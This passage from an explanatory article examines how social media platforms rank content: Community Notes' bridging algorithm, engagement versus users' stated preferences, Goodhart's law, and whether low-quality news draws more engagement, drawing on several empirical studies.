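|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |
| C | 10 of 10 | no ratings | 100% | −0.58 | 0.12 |

In a simple vote, C would come first and B last. For note A, the model predicts 1 for one camp and 0 for the other, using 0.3 + 0.2 ± 0.5. Note C's ratings are 0.7 above the baseline, which either helpfulness (the intercept) or a shared viewpoint could explain. Because the penalty on the intercept is five times as large, the total penalty is lowest when viewpoint accounts for five times as much of the 0.7 as helpfulness does. The intercept is therefore only about 0.12, and it would rise only if the other camp also approved of C.

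In the original system, a note became "helpful" and visible to everyone if its intercept was at least 0.40, and "not helpful" if its intercept was −0.08 or below. Only B would appear. X has since added more models and rules, but they still represent each viewpoint as a position on one line.

### Does it choose good notes?

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the notes on Twitter users outside the programme. In December 2021 they showed 7,387 people potentially misleading tweets, some with notes and some without. Notes chosen by matrix factorisation, the bridging method, made people 41% less likely to agree with a tweet's main claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a simple vote that required 84% of ratings to be helpful. Republicans rated the bridging notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, compared with 3 points among Democrats.

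A larger survey of 15,935 people in April 2022 found a smaller effect, 26%. This may be partly because it included some notes that scored too low for Twitter to show publicly. In an experiment on the live site, people who saw notes on posts were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet those posts than people who did not see the notes.

*Birdwatch* measures the bridging rule's effect on readers, but the rule may also affect contributors. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares the periods before and after Twitter introduced bridging in March 2022. Contributors and notes became less ideologically divided, while the quality of notes stayed about the same. Contributors may have learned to write for both sides, since one-sided notes no longer appeared. But new people were also joining, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the change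 was due to them.

Andreou and Sirivianos question whether one dimension can describe the disagreement. They refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes and added a second dimension. On ratings not used to fit the model, the first dimension reduced the prediction error by 0.069, the second by a further 0.019 and a third by less than 0.001. The first dimension corresponds roughly to political left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

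To check that the second dimension was more than a difference between topics, they estimated raters' positions without notes on COVID or Ukraine. Those positions still helped predict how the same people rated notes on both topics. This shows that raters differ in some second way that carries across topics, though not necessarily in their trust in institutions.

A vaccine note that cites a health agency might please readers on the left and right who trust the agency and annoy sceptics in both parties. Andreou and Sirivianos studied notes with at least 100 ratings that, like this one, barely divided raters politically. X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on a second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

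Adding a second dimension would not be enough to get these notes published, because their intercepts are low in both models. Some may be unhelpful. X would have to decide which disagreements a note needs to bridge. Requiring agreement across both dimensions would be stricter than the current rule, and accepting agreement across either would be looser.

### Subjects on which nobody agrees

Raters from opposing camps agree easily about fraud. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X published 27% of notes about scams, but only 7% of those about elections or immigration and 6% of those about Israel and Gaza. So written notes are least likely to appear on divisive political subjects, where a correction might matter most.

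A feed could have the same problem. *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics* (Milli, Thorburn and colleagues) examined 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple form of bridging raised the quality of the sites near the top of the ranking, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. The paper suggests that a platform that wants to keep those topics in the feed may need to account for topic. It might, for instance, compare an article on abortion with other articles on abortion instead of with recipes.

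Small minorities face a harder problem because they may not form a camp of their own. Suppose they make up 5% of the left and 5% of the right, and 70% of everyone else enjoys a joke at their expense. Even if nobody in the minority likes it, the joke has 66.5% approval on both sides, so a system that measures only left and right approval would promote it. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that a prejudice can bridge left and right, and suggest that some uses of bridging will need extra constraints.

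Treating the minority as a third group would lower the joke's lowest approval rate to zero. But if every small group counts, each can block anything it dislikes, including accurate reports about itself. The tenants' post might fail either way, because landlords would have to approve of it.

Community Notes can also reduce the influence of people who often dissent. The original version excluded raters from the final calculation if fewer than 66% of their early ratings matched the provisional verdicts. This rule and a similar one for note writers removed about half of all raters. The rules probably excluded many careless or malicious people, but also some who were right when most others were wrong. Alimohammadi and colleagues, whose 2026 paper Andreou and Sirivianos summarise, argue that such systems press minority raters towards the majority view. The paper proposes giving more weight to raters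 who have proved reliable, even when they disagree with the rest.

Fake accounts are another weakness. Bhadani and colleagues note that an attacker could build a fake audience from both parties to promote an item, or a one-sided audience to demote it. In a simulation by Truong and colleagues, small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes Community Notes showed.

### Inferring people's politics

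To calculate the variance of an audience's politics, a platform needs to know or guess each person's politics. Bhadani and colleagues' participants answered a survey, but most platform users have never stated their party. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs, sexual orientation and certain other traits, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to data that reveal these traits indirectly. The prohibition may therefore apply even when a company only infers someone's politics from their likes.

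Community Notes collects no party labels, but its viewpoint scores may still reveal people's politics. Andreou and Sirivianos report that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the scores with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that the scores followed a left–right scale. Using ratings instead of a questionnaire spares people an intrusive question about their politics, but the platform can still infer the answer.

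A platform could instead rely on a panel of volunteers who state their politics and agree to this use of their data. Bhadani and colleagues suggest something similar, modelled on the consumer panels used in market research, partly because fake accounts could not easily join. But if one user in a thousand sees a post, a panel of 6,890 would include about seven of its viewers, too few to estimate how diverse its audience is. A panel would therefore work better for judging news sites, which many people visit, than for judging individual posts.

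### Countries without two sides

The scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican has no equivalent in a country with six parties, or one where the main division is over religion, language or independence. Matrix factorisation is more flexible, since it finds whichever disagreement best explains the ratings. But with only one dimension, it leaves out any other disagreements or blends them together.

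Polis, a tool for public consultations that Taiwan has used, sorts participants into two to five groups according to how they vote on each other's statements. According to Ovadya and Thorburn, it then shows how much each group supports each statement. This suits a country with several camps, but agreement becomes harder to find as the number of groups grows. A statement with support of 60%, 55%, 50% and 20% in four groups does well if it is scored by its average support, but badly if it is scored by its support in the least favourable group.

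A second dimension of disagreement can matter outside American politics, as Greek notes on X show. Andreou and Sirivianos found that these notes were less divisive than the average note on the left–right dimension but considerably more divisive on the second. X published 7.8% of the Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes.

The main cause of that gap was a shortage of raters. A typical Greek note received 19 ratings, compared with 37 for notes overall. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated that X would publish 11.7% of Greek notes, about the same as the global rate. Of the ten language communities they studied, only Hindi remained below the global rate after this adjustment, at 9.3%. For Greek users, recruiting more raters would probably help more than modeling their politics better. Only 1,921 of the 2.33 million notes were in Greek, so most misleading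 Greek posts probably never receive a note.

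## Engagement and what users value

Community Notes raters report directly whether a note helped them. Feeds rarely collect such reports and instead infer what users want from their behavior, but people react to posts for many reasons besides being glad to have seen them.

A user may choose to click, reply or keep watching, and an hour later wish the platform had shown her something else. If a headline reports only that a senator's remark stunned the room, she has to click before she can tell whether the story interests her. If the story infuriates her, she may write a reply, which X's value model weights more heavily than a like. She may also watch a tenth short video at midnight after promising herself to stop at two.

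Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which people show by what they choose, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preferences, because it assumes that a user who reacts to a post wanted to see it.

### One more potato chip

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips within reach. The host can't tell from this whether to refill the bowl, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely refill it.

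Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two selves. The impulsive self continues to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, taking into account that it will sometimes lose control. Once the app is open, it can leave only when the last item did not appeal to the impulsive self. The researchers count only the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

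Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls moreishness.

While the reflective self is interested, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that she has had enough, but the impulsive self keeps scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the two phases gives

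items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If a user expects the net benefit to be negative, she doesn't open the app. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish, with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
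| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, a user's visits triple in length while their value to her falls to nothing, and then she quits. This could explain the familiar case of a very heavy user who suddenly announces that she is deleting her account.

The platform could instead improve its content so that posts hold her real interest for longer, raising q from one half to two thirds while keeping p at 0. She would then see 3 items per visit instead of 2, and her net benefit would rise from 4 to 6. Raising p to 0.5 would also lengthen her visits to 3 items, but her benefit would fall from 4 to 3. The platform therefore cannot tell from the length of her visits whether her benefit rose or fell.

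Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap might watch two short videos, each worth 4 to her and taking up time worth 1, for a net benefit of 6. If she instead watches a padded series of five videos, each worth 2 and taking the same time, her net benefit falls to 5 while the platform gets more than twice the engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content in their model leaves users worse off than the best available content, it is either more moreish or holds their interest for longer while giving less value per item. If none of the content is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximising engagement does users almost no harm.

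The platform in this model is designed only to make people happy and has no advertisements to sell, but it still fails because it misreads their behaviour. Changing how a company makes money would therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

A platform could look for signs of moreishness by changing the app. If it inserts a reminder to take a break and many people leave immediately, they had probably already stopped enjoying themselves. If automatic playback greatly increases viewing of celebrity gossip but hardly affects science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

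The paper contains no data on real users. It also assumes people can accurately predict how much a visit will be worth to them, and it leaves out habit, although recent research suggests habit plays a large part in overuse. The model shows how engagement and user value could diverge, but whether they do on a real platform has to be measured.

### Asking Twitter users about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American adults in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. All used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. The researchers recruited them through a website for paid online tasks.

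Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown them, while an overlay hid the tweets from early view. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. They left out advertisements and mixed the two sets in random order, so participants could not tell which feed a tweet came from.

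For every tweet, participants then rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy its author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. They also said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it changed their feelings towards each side.

The table gives the difference between the engagement-based and chronological feeds in standard deviations. A positive figure means the engagement-based feed had more of the quality.

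| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | not asked | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | not asked | +0.24 |
| Warmth towards the other side after reading | not asked | −0.17 |
| Warmth towards one's own side after reading | not asked | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

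Political tweets in the engagement-based feed were much angrier than those in the chronological feed, and users valued them modestly less. As a rough guide, if both sets of ratings followed bell curves of the same width, a random political tweet from the engagement-based feed would be angrier than one from the chronological feed about 70% of the time, and users would prefer the chronological one about 55% of the time.

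Across all tweets, people slightly preferred what the algorithm chose, so it must have done better with tweets about sport, work, jokes and other non-political subjects than with tweets about politics. This fits the chips and salad comparison, since engagement seems to be a tolerable guide to what people value on some subjects and a poor one on others.

The researchers had expected the engagement-based feed to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that Twitter tested its algorithms on whether users returned. Readers did feel happier (by 0.12 standard deviations), but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, and anger rose most.

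The two feeds differed in content as well as order. Twitter's personalised feed included tweets from strangers, so part of the gap may reflect whose tweets people saw. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts that it has recommended. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and answering detailed questions about twenty tweets is tiring. Milli and colleagues repeated the judgements about the tweets themselves with the language model GPT-4 and got similar results, which makes it less likely that the readers' own politics distorted those judgements.

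Participants reported their feelings immediately after each tweet, so their answers don't show whether the feelings lasted. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that switched people to a chronological feed for up to three months found no measurable change in affective polarization.

### Ranking by what people say they want

The researchers then built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want to see them. They kept the ten tweets with the highest scores, breaking ties at random.

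Compared with the engagement-based feed, this one contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, less partisanship and less hostility between the political sides. But partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because the feed showed fewer of the other side's tweets. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer attacks on Democrats but about as many attacks on Republicans as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides were no better than with the engagement-based feed.

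A user may therefore want, on reflection, to hear less from people she disagrees with. A platform may have to trade off giving her what she wants against reducing political division. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and others found the reverse for race and religion. Ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own group than ranking by engagement did. People may favour their own party more deliberately, and less by reflex, than their own race or religion.

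When Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets that a participant wanted equally by ranking the less hostile one higher, the feed contained far less hostility without showing people more from their own side. Ties were common because participants had only three possible answers, so a platform could have considerable room to pursue other aims without overriding anyone's preference.

The exercise gave stated preferences an advantage, because the researchers ranked tweets by answers people had already given. A platform would have to predict those answers and would make errors. But the exercise also limited what stated preferences could achieve, because the engagement algorithm had picked about half of the available tweets. A platform with thousands of candidates might find courteous tweets from the other side that people would be happy to read.

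### What replies reveal

A more recent study of X may help explain which reactions give its algorithm a poor signal of what users value. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and security. The researchers used a language model to identify which of these values were expressed in each post in the users' feeds. They calculated how closely the values in various sets of posts matched the user's own, on a scale from −1 (opposite order of importance) to 1 (same order).

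Posts from the accounts people followed matched people's own values moderately well (0.30), but the values that X's ranking promoted from among those posts did not (−0.15). The table gives the figures by party, and also covers the posts people reacted to in the next 24 hours.

| Match with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X's ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
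| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but whether they replied depended little on the match. If a Democrat argues with a post she finds appalling, the model may then predict that she will reply to similar posts, and a large weight on replies would lead the ranking to show her more of them. Epstein and colleagues propose this loop as an explanation but did not test it experimentally. In a second round of the study, X's ranking again favoured posts that conflicted with Democrats' values (−0.20) and slightly favoured posts that matched Republicans' values (0.04).

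The figures for replies come from a small sample. The study recorded 961 reactions with labelled values, from 149 people, and only 6.8% of reactions were replies. If that proportion holds for the labelled reactions, they included about 65 replies. A clash between a post's values and a reader's also doesn't prove that the reader regrets seeing the post. For example, a nurse who cares most about helping others may still be glad to read about burglaries on her street.

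### Value as a hidden variable

A platform could try to estimate how strongly a like, a reply or a click indicates that someone valued a post. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) did this in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, using data on millions of Twitter users. All three had ties to the company, as an intern, an employee and a paid consultant. They applied the method to notifications in which Twitter recommends a tweet, for instance because several accounts have liked it, but not to the home feed.

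The model treats value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if she doesn't. The aim is to calculate P(V = 1) given everything the user did, and to rank by that probability instead of by a hand-weighted sum of reactions.

To give V a meaning, the method needs one action whose relation to value the designers are willing to assume. They call it the anchor, and chose the "See less often" button. They assumed that a user who presses it never values the notification:

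P(V = 1 | "See less often") = 0

Three further assumptions make it possible to work out the other probabilities. First, a user's chance of pressing the button must depend on whether she values the notification, whatever else she has done. Second, pressing it must not cause any of the other recorded actions. Third, once she has pressed it, whether she opened or clicked on the notification beforehand must not change the estimate of value.

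The designers also had to choose a starting probability, so they assumed that users value half of all recommended notifications. They used older data in which Twitter had sent some notifications at random, and assumed that users valued none of those.

In a hypothetical example, Twitter sends 100,000 recommended notifications. Users value 50,000 of them and click on 20,000. Users also click on 15% of notifications sent at random, which by assumption nobody values. They should therefore click on 15% of the 50,000 recommendations they don't value, or 7,500. The other 12,500 clicks are on notifications they value, so there is a 62.5% chance that a user values a notification they click on.

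The anchor extends this to rarer actions. Suppose users press "See less often" on 600 of the notifications they clicked. All 600 must be among the 7,500 unvalued ones, so users press the button on 8% of the unvalued notifications they click. Now suppose they reply to 1,000 of the clicked notifications and press the button on 8 of these. If the 8% rate still applies, 100 of the 1,000 are unvalued and 900 are valued, so the probability of value given a reply is 90%.

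On Twitter's real data, the full model produced these estimates:

| Action | Probability that the user valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicking on it in the notifications tab | 0.652 |
| Opening it from the phone's home screen | 0.685 |
| Watching a video | 0.772 |
| Lingering more than 6 seconds | 0.802 |
| Clicking a link in the tweet | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.932 |
| Lingering more than 12 seconds | 0.948 |
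| Liking | 0.949 |
| Retweeting | 0.956 |
| Lingering more than 20 seconds | 0.991 |
| Quoting | 1.0 |

The order looks sensible, and the model can also account for combinations of behaviors. If a user opened a notification from her home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the probability rose to 0.906. If she clicked the notification while already in the app, a long stay afterwards left the probability at 0.641, presumably because she would have stayed anyway. A simple weighted sum adds the same amount for the long stay in both cases.

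The estimates depend heavily on the model's structure. An earlier version did not account for people often clicking on a notification before deciding they want to see fewer like it. In that version, the estimated probability that a user valued a notification they clicked on was only 0.316, and most actions seemed to indicate that the user did not value the notification. A still simpler version produced impossible negative probabilities for most actions.

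### Does an angry user press the button?

Our user might get a notification about the contentious news story, write a furious reply and get into an argument. If she doesn't press "See less often", the model counts the notification as probably valued. That may be right if she enjoyed the argument. But she may not press the button even if she regrets the whole evening, because she was busy arguing or wants to see whether anyone answers her.

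The model assumes that, among people who don't value a notification, those who reply to it press the button as often as those who only click on the notification, which was 8% of the time in the invented example. If angry repliers press the button only 2% of the time, the same 8 presses imply 400 unvalued notifications instead of 100, and the probability of value falls from 90% to 60%. Twitter's data cannot show which rate is right, because nobody observes value directly.

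The estimate for quotes shows the same weakness more clearly. The method gives a probability of 1 when almost nobody who quotes a tweet also presses "See less often". Yet people often quote tweets to mock them. They may want more tweets to mock, but that is valuing them only in a loose sense.

Milli and colleagues were careful about such problems elsewhere, rejecting the like as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation politely. They recommended checking the estimates against surveys and watching whether more people complained or quit, but they report only whether the probabilities were in a plausible order. The 0.932 for a reply is best read as the probability that a notification is not the kind people tell Twitter to stop sending.

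Even taken at face value, these estimates don't support treating a reply as much better evidence than a like. In the model, a reply was slightly weaker evidence than a like, but Twitter's revised 2023 weights counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like. The rarity of replies explains some of that weight, and Twitter's wish to encourage conversation may explain more of it.

### Posts that a few people would love

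A like also doesn't show how much someone enjoyed a post. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) examines what a platform loses by ignoring this. In the paper's model, users don't act on impulse and always choose the option they expect to enjoy most, but engagement is still a poor target.

On each visit, the platform recommends two items and the user picks one or neither. Popular items please everybody moderately, with an average value of 1. Niche items delight a small fraction of users and mildly disappoint the rest. If that fraction is 1%, for example, a niche item is worth 99 to those users and −1 to everyone else, for an average of 0.

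If fans of niche items are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by always recommending two popular items. A typical user picks one of them on about 84% of visits. If the platform replaces one with a niche item, she picks something on only about 76% of visits. But if the platform only ever recommends popular items, it never discovers which users are fans of the niche ones.

The alternative policy starts by recommending one item of each type. It keeps doing so while the user's choices suggest that she may be a fan, and otherwise switches to two popular items. Most people soon reveal that they aren't fans, so the platform loses little by experimenting. The table compares this policy with always recommending popular items. The discount factor is the weight the platform gives each visit relative to the one before it, so 0 means that only today's visit counts.

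| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in user value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform could thus raise user value by half while giving up almost no engagement. Nearly all the gain goes to the fans. Their enjoyment rises greatly, but their engagement can rise only from 84% of visits to 100%, because the platform counts one choice per visit whether the user is mildly pleased or overjoyed.

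The 53% figure is not an estimate for any real platform, because the model makes each fan's enjoyment grow in proportion to how rare fans are, which guarantees a large gain. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with less extreme tastes that the platform did not know in advance. When strong niche tastes were rare enough, engagement again fell slightly and user value rose substantially. A modest practical lesson is that a feed showing dozens of posts can use a few of them to learn about a user's less common interests. If it doesn't, the user loses value, but engagement figures will barely show the loss.

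### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Critics often apply the law to engagement, but they tend to treat two different problems as one.

A proxy may simply be noisy. Some clicks come from curiosity or accident, and would even if no platform ranked by clicks. Suppose a post's score is its true value plus random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A post that scores 4 points above average will then be about 2 points above average in value. A platform that picks the highest-scoring posts still gets better ones than it would by choosing at random, and they get better as it becomes more selective.

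Goodhart's law concerns a proxy that works until someone optimizes it too hard. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which more moreish posts are also more enjoyable, as is often true in practice. The next table uses the same formulas as before, with W = 1 and q = 0.5, but an item's value now rises with its moreishness (v = 2 + 2p).

| Moreishness (p) | Value per item (v) | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
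|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.75 | 3.50 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.84 | 3.68 | 7.25 | 0.11 |

An engineer who studied only the first three rows would find that longer visits and happier users go together, and might reasonably decide to maximise visit length. Past the third row, each further increase makes the user worse off. The engineer's data would be accurate, but maximising visit length would take the platform beyond the range the data covered.

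More data and a wider mix of signals can reduce noise, but they don't help once the relationship between the proxy and what users value has reversed, because extra observations from the old range still support the old conclusion. The platform would then need to limit how strongly it optimizes for the proxy, or keep comparing the proxy with some independent measure. Publishers who learn to produce whatever scores well can also break the relationship, even if readers' tastes never change.

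In the Twitter audit, the engagement-based feed did worse for political tweets than a feed with no ranking. A merely noisy proxy should still have done better than no ranking, so noise alone seems an inadequate explanation, though tweets from strangers may account for part of the result. Because the audit measured a single moment, it can't show whether engagement used to be a good guide to political tweets or never was.

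### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. One reason is that a user must give up forty minutes to watch a forty-minute lecture, but can tick a box saying she likes lectures with almost no effort. People may also tell a researcher what they think the researcher hopes to hear, and their answers often predict their later choices badly. Platforms also have far more data on behaviour than survey answers, so even an accurate survey may provide little information about a particular user and a particular post.

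Stated preferences can also be aspirational. Someone who asks for more foreign news and then scrolls past all of it may be describing the person she would like to be. Kleinberg and colleagues resolve such conflicts in their model by defining the reflective self as the real one, which is a moral assumption that no data could prove. A tired person who chooses a silly video over a documentary hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and a platform that insisted on the documentary would be patronising her.

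This argument is weaker for anger than for silly videos. Participants in the Twitter audit judged specific tweets they had just read, so they had little need to imagine an ideal self. Aspiration also doesn't easily explain why they would reject the algorithm's political tweets but slightly prefer its choices overall. Politeness might explain it, because some people may enjoy a hostile tweet but not want to admit it to a researcher. The audit cannot rule this out.

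Defenders of engagement have a better argument in retention, because returning the next day is a more deliberate choice than continuing to scroll. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so the number of visitors carries information about value. Suppose two users both have v = 3 and q = 0.5, as before, but one has W = 1 and the other, who has better things to do, has W = 2.

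| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit if W = 1 | Net benefit if W = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 3.50 | 2.50 | −1.00, so she leaves |

A platform that looked only at the people still visiting would see visits lengthen by 31% and consider this a success, even though it had lost half its visitors. LT7 can mislead in the same way, because it rises when occasional visitors leave for good.

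But the user who stayed is worse off too, and her return doesn't show it. She will keep coming back as long as a visit is worth slightly more to her than the alternative. Retention can therefore show that the platform is better than the alternative, but not how much better it could be. People also return out of habit or because their friends are there. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that regular use proves value.

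The two kinds of evidence can also be checked against each other. At Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, staff from several large platforms agreed that adding predicted survey answers to the ranking can improve retention. If those answers reflected only who users wished to be, ranking by them should not make users more likely to return.

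## Engagement and the reliability of information

A user can be glad to have seen a false post and say in a survey that it was worth her time. Engagement could therefore track a post's value to users quite well and still be a poor guide to the quality of its information.

The claim that unreliable news gets more engagement can refer to total engagement, to engagement per post, or to engagement with posts by the same author. These comparisons can have opposite results. Suppose Ana has many followers and mostly posts links to reliable news sites, while Ben has few followers and mostly posts links to unreliable ones.

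| User | Reliable links | Average reactions | Unreliable links | Average reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 40 | 11 |
| Both | 100 | 91 | 50 | 31 |

Reliable links get 9,100 reactions in total, compared with 1,540 for unreliable ones, and about three times as many per post. Yet Ana and Ben each get 10% more reactions when they post an unreliable link. The per-post gap arises only because Ana has more followers. If Ben had the large following instead, unreliable links would get nearly five times as many reactions per post as reliable ones, though the difference for each user would still be 10%.

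### News links on seven platforms

*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) analyses nearly 11 million posts from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn that linked to news sites. The researchers tried to collect every such post from January 2024, and used longer periods for GETTR and LinkedIn.

Each link's quality score comes from a list that rates 11,520 sites from 0 to 1. The list combines six sets of ratings by fact-checkers, journalists and academics. Its compilers estimated the missing ratings, then used principal component analysis to find the single score for each site that best summarises all six. Rounded to the nearest quarter, InfoWars scores 0, Breitbart 0.25, Fox News 0.5, the New York Times 0.75 and Reuters 1.

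Engagement was the number of likes plus reshares. A few posts get thousands of reactions and most get hardly any, so the researchers used the logarithm of the count. They then fitted, for each platform, a model of the form

log(engagement + 1) = user's baseline + b × quality of the source

The baseline accounts for everything constant about a user, such as how many followers she has or how well she writes, so b reflects only differences between posts by the same person. Applied to Ana and Ben, this method would recover the 10% regardless of the gap between their followings.

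On all seven platforms, a given user's posts got more engagement on average when they linked to lower-quality sites. With the platforms pooled, links to the worst sites got about 7% more engagement than links to the best. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for each site's politics or for whether it had a paywall. High-quality news still got far more engagement in total because people posted much more of it.

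The same-author effect is very small compared with the variation between posts. A rise of one standard deviation in quality went with a fall of 0.011 standard deviations in log engagement, so the number of likes on a single post is almost useless for judging the reliability of its source.

The gap also came more from good sites drawing few reactions than from bad sites drawing many. Links to Reuters and to four large American newspapers, including the New York Times and USA Today, drew comparatively few reactions. Readers may have already seen those stories elsewhere, or found little to react to in a plain agency report.

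Mosleh and colleagues found that neither conservative nor liberal news had a consistent advantage in engagement across platforms. Each got more engagement on platforms where most of the news had the same political leaning. Earlier studies of Twitter and Facebook had suggested that social media favours the right in general.

### How much to blame the algorithm

The link between low quality and engagement was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. The messaging app Telegram showed a similar pattern. The effect therefore does not require a ranking algorithm. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that it may simply reflect what readers prefer, such as novel, negative or moralising stories.

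Readers would account for the initial 7%, but an engagement ranking trained on their reactions could still add to it by showing those posts to more people.

X was the only platform in the study with view counts. A user's lower-quality links got more views there, but the relationship was only a fifth as strong as the one with engagement. X may have limited the spread of such posts because many users don't react to them, or the people who repost them may have few followers. Either way, the full advantage in engagement did not carry over to views that month. The study did not compare the same posts with and without ranking, so it can't show how much ranking added to a post's views. It also left out Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, mainly because researchers cannot collect individual users' posts there.

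### Engagement per follower

Newer figures cover those four platforms, as well as X and LinkedIn, but do not compare posts by the same author. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) uses about 3.3 million posts that fact-checkers and university researchers collected from France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. They identified accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation and accounts that were generally credible, leaving out politicians and parties. They counted likes, comments and shares per post for every 1,000 followers. The ratios below come from dividing the published averages.

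| Platform | Credible accounts | Low-credibility accounts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.7 | 8 | 11.4 |
| X | 1.26 | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| Facebook | 0.62 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Instagram | 4.3 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| TikTok | 12.7 | 27 | 2.1 |
| LinkedIn | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 (not significant) |

Science Feedback calls this ratio the "misinformation premium" and gives slightly higher values for Facebook (9) and Instagram (4).

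These ratios are much larger than 7%, but they compare different accounts. Credible accounts had much bigger audiences, averaging about 1.03 million followers on X against 115,000 for low-credibility accounts. Large accounts often get fewer reactions per follower, so the researchers repeated the comparison among accounts of similar size and still found a significant gap. But they could not control for every other difference. A national newspaper may have many followers who no longer use the app, and may post dozens of routine stories a day. Fact-checkers may also be more likely to notice a misleading account if its posts do well.

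Low-credibility accounts can have a large advantage in reactions per follower but little or no advantage in reactions per post. On TikTok, multiplying the average rate by the average following gives about 11,300 reactions per post for a credible account and 3,200 for a low-credibility one. On X, the figures are about 1,300 and 1,400. These are rough estimates, because rates tend to fall as followings grow.

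An earlier study, Science Feedback's *An unfair algorithmic advantage*, argues that platforms largely determine how well accounts perform, once one controls for followers. Mastodon is a counterexample, since readers there produced a gap without any ranking. The trend on X gives the argument more support, since the ratio there rose from about 4 in spring 2025 (first reported as 5 in Science Feedback (2025)) to about 10 that October. Readers' tastes seem unlikely to have changed so much in half a year. A change in X's ranking could explain the rise, but so could a change in which accounts the researchers included.

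### What Facebook found internally

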